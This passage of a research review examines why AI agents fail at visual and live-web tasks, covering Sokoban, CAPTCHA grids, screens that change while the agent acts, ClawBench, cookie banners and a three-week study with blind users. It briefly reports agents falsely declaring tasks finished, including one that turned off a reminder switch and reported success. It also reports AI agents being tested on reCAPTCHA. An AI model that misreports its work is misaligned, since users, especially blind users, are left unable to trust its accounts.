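The encoder must therefore have supplied enough information for about a third of the puzzles, but the untrained language part wasn't using it properly. This fits Zhang's finding that a model can represent the right depth order internally and still write the wrong one. So a "perception error" needn't be a fault in the vision encoder. Some of the gain may come from learning to operate the puzzle pages, such as when to drag and when to press Verify.

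Better page handling can't explain all of the improvement, because the trained model also improved on seven other benchmarks, five of which have no page to operate. The exact gains are uncertain in most cases because the trained model always chose the most probable next token, while the untrained one usually sampled at random. Both models ran the same way on VSI-Bench, which asks about the layout of real rooms in videos. Accuracy there rose from 50.5% to 60.4%, which is good evidence that the model learned something general about space.

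Ding and colleagues credit the cycle of acting, observing and adjusting for this transfer. Their results don't establish that, because they didn't train a comparison model on the same scenes without actions. The trained model also improved least (from 0.0% to 16.0%) on closed-loop manipulation, where that cycle matters most, and improved most (from 0.0% to 53.3%) on spatial relations, where it only has to select an answer in a fixed scene. The experiment also doesn't show why Astra, Opus or Argon misjudges depth, since a much larger model may fail for other reasons.

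Training on correct solutions also helped in *VisGym*, where Qwen2.5-VL-7B outperformed the leading models on most tasks after this training. Training both the vision and language parts usually worked best. Of the two, training the language part helped more, especially when some of the scene was hidden or the effect of a move was unknown. The exception was the puzzle with zoomed-in views, which requires matching fine detail and improved mainly when the vision part was trained.

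The type of solution shown in training also mattered. In one task, the model has to move a matchstick into place without knowing how far each command will move it. It succeeded 32.9% of the time after training on examples that made three moves towards the target, and 70.0% of the time after training on examples that used the first two moves to work out the scale and the third to reach the target. Many of the failures after the first kind of training therefore came from not knowing how to find out what an action does, which neither better vision nor a better plan would have fixed.

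Sokoban is the exception. When Zhang and colleagues trained the language part of Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking on 8,000 solved levels, its success rate with picture input didn't improve, and its success rate with text input fell from 32.4% to 18.7%. It made more moves per turn and reached more unsolvable positions. A list of correct pushes leaves out the bad ones the solver rejected, so it may teach a model to act confidently without checking ahead. In many TuringSpace puzzles, by contrast, the correct click shows which object the model should have noticed.

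### Why the answers differ

Some of the disagreement comes from differences between the tasks. Gemini 3.8 Flash reads flat Sokoban boards almost perfectly and solves 87.1% of the levels from pictures, but it solves only 30.1% of TuringSpace's puzzles. General weakness at planning can't easily explain that gap. Nobody has categorized this model's TuringSpace failures, but the errors of the three stronger models suggest that it also misjudges depth. A cluttered web page instead requires the agent to find small controls, work out which operations are hidden and check that the site has stored a change.

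The bottleneck also depends on how strong the model is. On flat boards, the smallest models fail to apply the rules, GPT-5 has trouble reading the picture, and GPT-6.1 reads it well enough that planning becomes the limit. A reported bottleneck can therefore go out of date even if the study was sound, because improving one ability exposes the next weakness.

The labelling rules would produce different counts even from identical runs. For example, one agent misread the email-reminder switch, turned it off and reported success. Ding and colleagues would record a perception error because the misreading came first. BreakingWeb's program would record a belief failure because the agent declared the task finished. The judge in *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* could record both a misread screen and a cognitive failure.

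Zhang and colleagues' method would test the model by telling it the switch's state in words, instead of labelling the run. Wu and colleagues did this in their study of switches and found that two models made the same visible mistake for different reasons.

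## Observation on live websites and with users

In most of the tests so far, the page doesn't change while the agent thinks. Live pages load late, show banners, change their images and sometimes expire, so an agent can fail a task on a live page that it would complete on an unchanging one.

### Puzzles that expire

In late 2025, Roundtable tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 on the demo page for Google's reCAPTCHA v2. The agents ran in Browser Use and had to pick the right squares in image grids. Over 75 trials, with 388 grid attempts in total, Claude passed 60% of its trials, Gemini 56% and GPT-5 28%. Newer models have replaced all three, so how they failed is now more informative than their scores. The table shows the success rate per attempt on each kind of grid.

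| Kind of grid | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine pictures that stay the same | 47.1% | 56.3% | 22.7% |
| Nine pictures, with new ones replacing those clicked | 21.2% | 13.3% | 2.1% |
| Sixteen squares, with objects that cross the borders | 0.0% | 1.9% | 1.1% |

Roundtable attributes GPT-5's low score to overthinking. GPT-5 wrote more reasoning at each step than the other models and kept revising its answer, clicking and unclicking the same square. Many of its puzzles expired before it finished.

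All three models tended to misunderstand the interface when new pictures replaced the ones they had clicked. They often chose the right squares at first but took the new pictures as a sign of an error. They then undid or repeated their clicks, sometimes until the task timed out. On the 16-square grids, the agents couldn't find the edges of objects, and the squares they selected formed near-perfect rectangles that almost never matched the correct selection.

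The percentages are consistent with 25 trials per model, which would give 95% confidence intervals of 41–77% for Claude, 37–73% for Gemini and 14–48% for GPT-5. GPT-5 probably did worse than Claude, but the true gap could be much smaller than 32 points. Success also depended heavily on the type of grid, which was set by Google's page. The percentages imply that more than half of the 388 attempts were on 16-square grids, and that the three models together solved about two of those.

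The same arithmetic gives GPT-5 about 160 attempts, compared with about 100 for Gemini, so a lack of attempts doesn't explain GPT-5's failures. Expired puzzles would explain why so few of its attempts succeeded, but so would wrong answers, and Roundtable doesn't report how many puzzles expired.

The instructions may have caused some of the overthinking. Roundtable told agents to "double-check your answer and confirm it is correct in an agent step" before clicking Verify, which added at least one slow turn to every attempt. All three models received this instruction, so it can't explain the whole gap between them, though GPT-5 may have followed it more literally. Roundtable could have tested this by removing the instruction or lowering GPT-5's reasoning effort. The company also sells bot detection, so it has a commercial interest in differences between people and agents. Its claim that people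 find the 16-square grids easiest is based on the researchers' own experience.

### The same task with and without a clock

Chen and Wang (2026), in *One Step, Four Clocks*, tested the effect of time directly by running the same agents on the same tasks in three modes. In Paused, the screen freezes while the agent thinks. In Replay, the agent sees the screen change, but an action that was right for the first screen still counts. In Live, the action has to be right when it arrives. Each agent first had to pass the task in Paused, so a general inability to do the task can't explain a failure in Live.

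One task is to click a notification that disappears after four seconds, but Qwen3.8-27B needed 5.3 seconds. It succeeded in every Paused and Replay trial and failed in every Live one, even though it had identified the right target.

An agent can also fail even when it meets the deadline. In another task, a banner appears two seconds after the page and moves the button the agent needs. The agent clicked the button's old position and missed in all 100 trials. When the harness replaced the coordinates with the button's latest position just before the click, all 100 trials succeeded. Someone reading the failed traces might record a grounding error because the click landed beside the button, even though the agent had aimed correctly based on its screenshot.

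Restarting the model when the page changes can make it miss its target. When the agent had to click a balloon drifting at two pixels per second, its original click hit every time. Restarting the model whenever the balloon had moved six pixels made it miss every time, because the balloon kept drifting during the second round of thinking. When the balloon jumped once and then stayed still, restarting worked in 99 of 100 trials. Restarting therefore helps if the page has settled, but may not if it is still changing.

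Chen and Wang designed their five tasks so that the screen would change at an awkward moment. The results show that timing alone can cause failure, but not how often it does in ordinary use.

In *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch*, Su, Shao and colleagues (2026) cite an average gap of 6.5 seconds between looking at the screen and acting on OSWorld's desktop tasks. The screen can change during that gap, so they added a small model that watches it, interrupts the agent's reasoning when something important appears, and cancels actions whose target has gone.

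On 49 web tasks with changing pages, the watcher raised a large agent's success rate from 39.5% to 44.2%, a gain of about two tasks, but didn't raise a smaller agent's. On 100 desktop tasks, success was about the same with the watcher (68.0%) as without it (66.3%), though with it the agent spent a third less time on everything other than reasoning. Either outdated screens cause only a small share of the failures on these tasks, or the watcher misses many of the changes that matter.

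### Everyday tasks on real sites

In *ClawBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 153 tasks, such as ordering food or applying for a job, on 144 live platforms. Their software blocked the final request, so no real order or application went through. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, completed 33.3% of the tasks.

Agents were slower than people on these sites. The median task took a person about four and a half minutes, Sonnet about ten, and GLM-5 nearly 29. Almost half of GLM-5's runs hit the 30-minute limit without passing.

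Failed runs also tended to use more browser tool calls than successful ones. Sonnet's median was 120 calls in failed runs and 64 in successful ones, and Gemini 3 Flash's medians were 74 and 45. Zhang and colleagues conclude that many failures come from unproductive repetition rather than too little exploration. But hard tasks also need more actions, so part of the difference would remain even without repetition.

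Comparing models on the same task avoids that problem. The researchers describe three attempts to create a Doodle meeting poll with four one-hour slots. Qwen 3.5 identified week-by-week navigation as slow, switched to the month view and finished in about four and a half minutes. GPT-5.4 couldn't find stable controls for the time slots and stopped without finishing after trying about a dozen scripts.

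Gemini 3 Flash ran for 25 minutes. It wrote one passage of reasoning near the start, then spent about 108 turns requesting a page element that didn't exist, adding the same word to the element's name each time. The agent reasoned very little, although the length of the run alone might suggest overthinking. A little more reasoning could have helped it detect that the requests were failing.

Many runs ended just before the final click on a button such as Submit or Place Order. Zhang and colleagues call this "last-mile hesitation", but their example doesn't show hesitation. Sonnet had put the right skincare products in its basket but was still typing the street address when the run ended after 173 seconds, so the form wasn't ready to submit.

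The researchers also read 26 of Sonnet's failed runs closely. Eight had run into bot detection, seven had stopped before the final step, and three were stuck in loops on pages that kept changing. One loop, on Airbnb, lasted 1,204 actions. Bot detection can stop an agent that reads the page well, so those eight failures are poor evidence about perception or planning.

One "wrong product" label is doubtful too. The instruction was to order one 20-piece box of chicken nuggets on DoorDash, and Sonnet chose one. According to the label, it should have chosen two 10-piece boxes. The run still failed because Sonnet never completed the checkout.

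GPT-5.4's score of 6.5% is even harder to interpret because its median run sent no web requests, which means at least half of its runs never loaded a page. The same model passed more than 80% of the tasks in ComponentBench, where it did operate the controls.

The AI judge that scored the runs was also unreliable for this model. It passed 10 of GPT-5.4's runs and a human reviewer passed 13, but they never passed the same run. The 130 verdicts they agreed on, out of 153, were all fails. The judge did much better on Sonnet, where it passed 51 runs, the reviewer passed 53, and they agreed on 47 of those passes.

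### Banners that cover the page

In *BrowserArena*, Anupam, Brown and colleagues (2025) studied a more ordinary obstacle, the privacy banner. They gave five models 80 tasks on the BBC's website, which reliably showed one. Four of the models received both a text list of the page's elements and screenshots with numbered marks. DeepSeek-R1, which can't process images, received only the text.

| Model | Noticed the banner | Closed it, as a share of runs that noticed it | Declared the task finished |
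|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 7.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 98.8% | 17.7% | 3.8% |
| o4-mini | 91.3% | 17.8% | 23.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 4.7% | 7.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.0% | – | 53.8% |

Claude, Llama and o4-mini noticed the banner almost every time but rarely closed it. They may have misunderstood how to dismiss it, or the harness may have left the right button out of its list of elements. The published figures are not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

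Anupam and colleagues conclude that DeepSeek-R1 misled users by declaring tasks finished with the banner still open. But a banner that covers a headline in the screenshot doesn't necessarily remove it from the page's text, so the banner may not have kept R1 from reading what it needed. An AI judge recorded only whether the agent said it had succeeded, and nobody checked whether its answers were right. R1 also came first in the study's main comparison, in which people submitted tasks and chose between two agents' attempts at them.

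The BBC tasks exaggerate how often cookie banners matter because the researchers chose a site that always showed one. Participants in the main comparison also labelled the steps the agents took, and trouble with these banners appears in only 12 of the 218 sets of feedback.

### When the website is the problem

Some apparent failures on live sites aren't the agent's fault. *WebFovea* (2026) reports that about 45 of 100 public tasks were not answered correctly by any version of its agent. The reference answer was outdated or used a different definition in 13 of the tasks, and the researchers couldn't reach the website from their network in another 16. Some tasks have more than one problem, but these two probably account for more than half of the failures. The paper recommends storing a dated screenshot with each reference answer so that later researchers can tell whether the site has changed.

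Even a carefully repeated test on live websites may give a different result. *TimeWarp* (2026) argues against benchmarking on the live web partly because researchers cannot control whether site owners change their content or block automated visitors. If an agent's score drops between March and June, the agent could have gotten worse, a shop could have redesigned its checkout, or more sites could have begun to block the agent.

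An agent can also fail on a poorly built page when it would succeed on a better one. AudioEye, which sells accessibility services, ran 1,560 attempts on six websites. On the site with the most accessibility problems, fixing them raised task completion from 31% to 96%, according to the newsletter A11y explained (2026), in *AI agents promise digital independence, but what does the research actually show?* The typical gain is probably smaller, since this was the worst site and AudioEye has a commercial interest in the result. But the result is consistent with ComponentBench, where some models did much worse without the accessibility tree.

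### Eight blind users over three weeks

Some of the people who could benefit most from these agents can't easily check what an agent has done. In *Are We There Yet?*, Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues (2026) asked eight blind people to use an agent on their own computers for three weeks. The participants gave it 1,258 commands in 12 Windows programs, including Word, Excel and Zoom. The study excluded web applications, so it is evidence about the same kinds of failure but not about how often they occur in a browser.

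The agent used GPT-5, which received both screenshots and a text description of each program's controls. It gave the user audio feedback after each action. Four annotators judged that it had completed 52.5% of the commands, partly completed 34.3% and failed 13.2%. In the partly completed tasks, it got through about two thirds of the necessary steps, on average, before the task broke down.

The annotators, who could give an attempt several labels, found what they call grounding errors in 24.6% of the 597 unsuccessful attempts. This category includes clicks in the wrong place, but also controls that the agent invented or looked for in the wrong menu. For example, when a user asked to protect a document with a password, the agent looked under Word's Home tab instead of Review, which more accurate clicking wouldn't have fixed.

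In another 21.4%, the agent didn't find an option hidden in a menu or dialog. It told one user that Word had no setting for custom margins, although it does. In 17.1%, it relied on a familiar procedure instead of the screen in front of it. When asked to insert a comment, it went to the Review tab because Word's documentation describes that route, though the button was visible under Home. Qwen3.8-Max made a similar mistake when it relied on a remembered rule about stacking instead of the picture of the ball.

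The agent also had trouble judging when to stop in 17.6% of the 431 partly completed attempts. In Excel, it created the new sheet a user had asked for, then kept adding more. It could also stop too early. When a user wanted to save a file as a PDF, it chose the right format but never clicked the final Save button. A sighted person would probably notice the extra sheets or the open dialog at a glance, while a screen-reader user may have to go through the program's controls to find out what happened.

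The success rate is less precise than the reported 95% interval of 49.8–55.3% implies. The commands came from only eight people and covered 304 distinct tasks, many repeated with different wording or values. The researchers calculated the interval as if all attempts were independent, but repeated attempts at the same task by the same person aren't. The researchers also encouraged participants to give at least ten commands a day, so some commands may not be ones people would normally give an agent.

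The rate also leaves out tasks people decided not to try. Some participants kept the agent away from banking, passwords and personal documents. After repeated failures with advanced formatting in Word, some stopped asking for similar edits in OneNote. The agent's success rate could therefore rise over the three weeks even if the agent didn't improve, because users had stopped giving it tasks they expected it to fail.

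In interviews, participants often wanted help with part of a task, such as finding a hidden control or learning what had changed after an action. They also wanted to approve steps that would be hard to undo. One participant said, "I want it to ask me before clicking something important." Asking would slow the agent down, but it could keep an agent that has misread a switch or menu from making a change that the user has to find and reverse.
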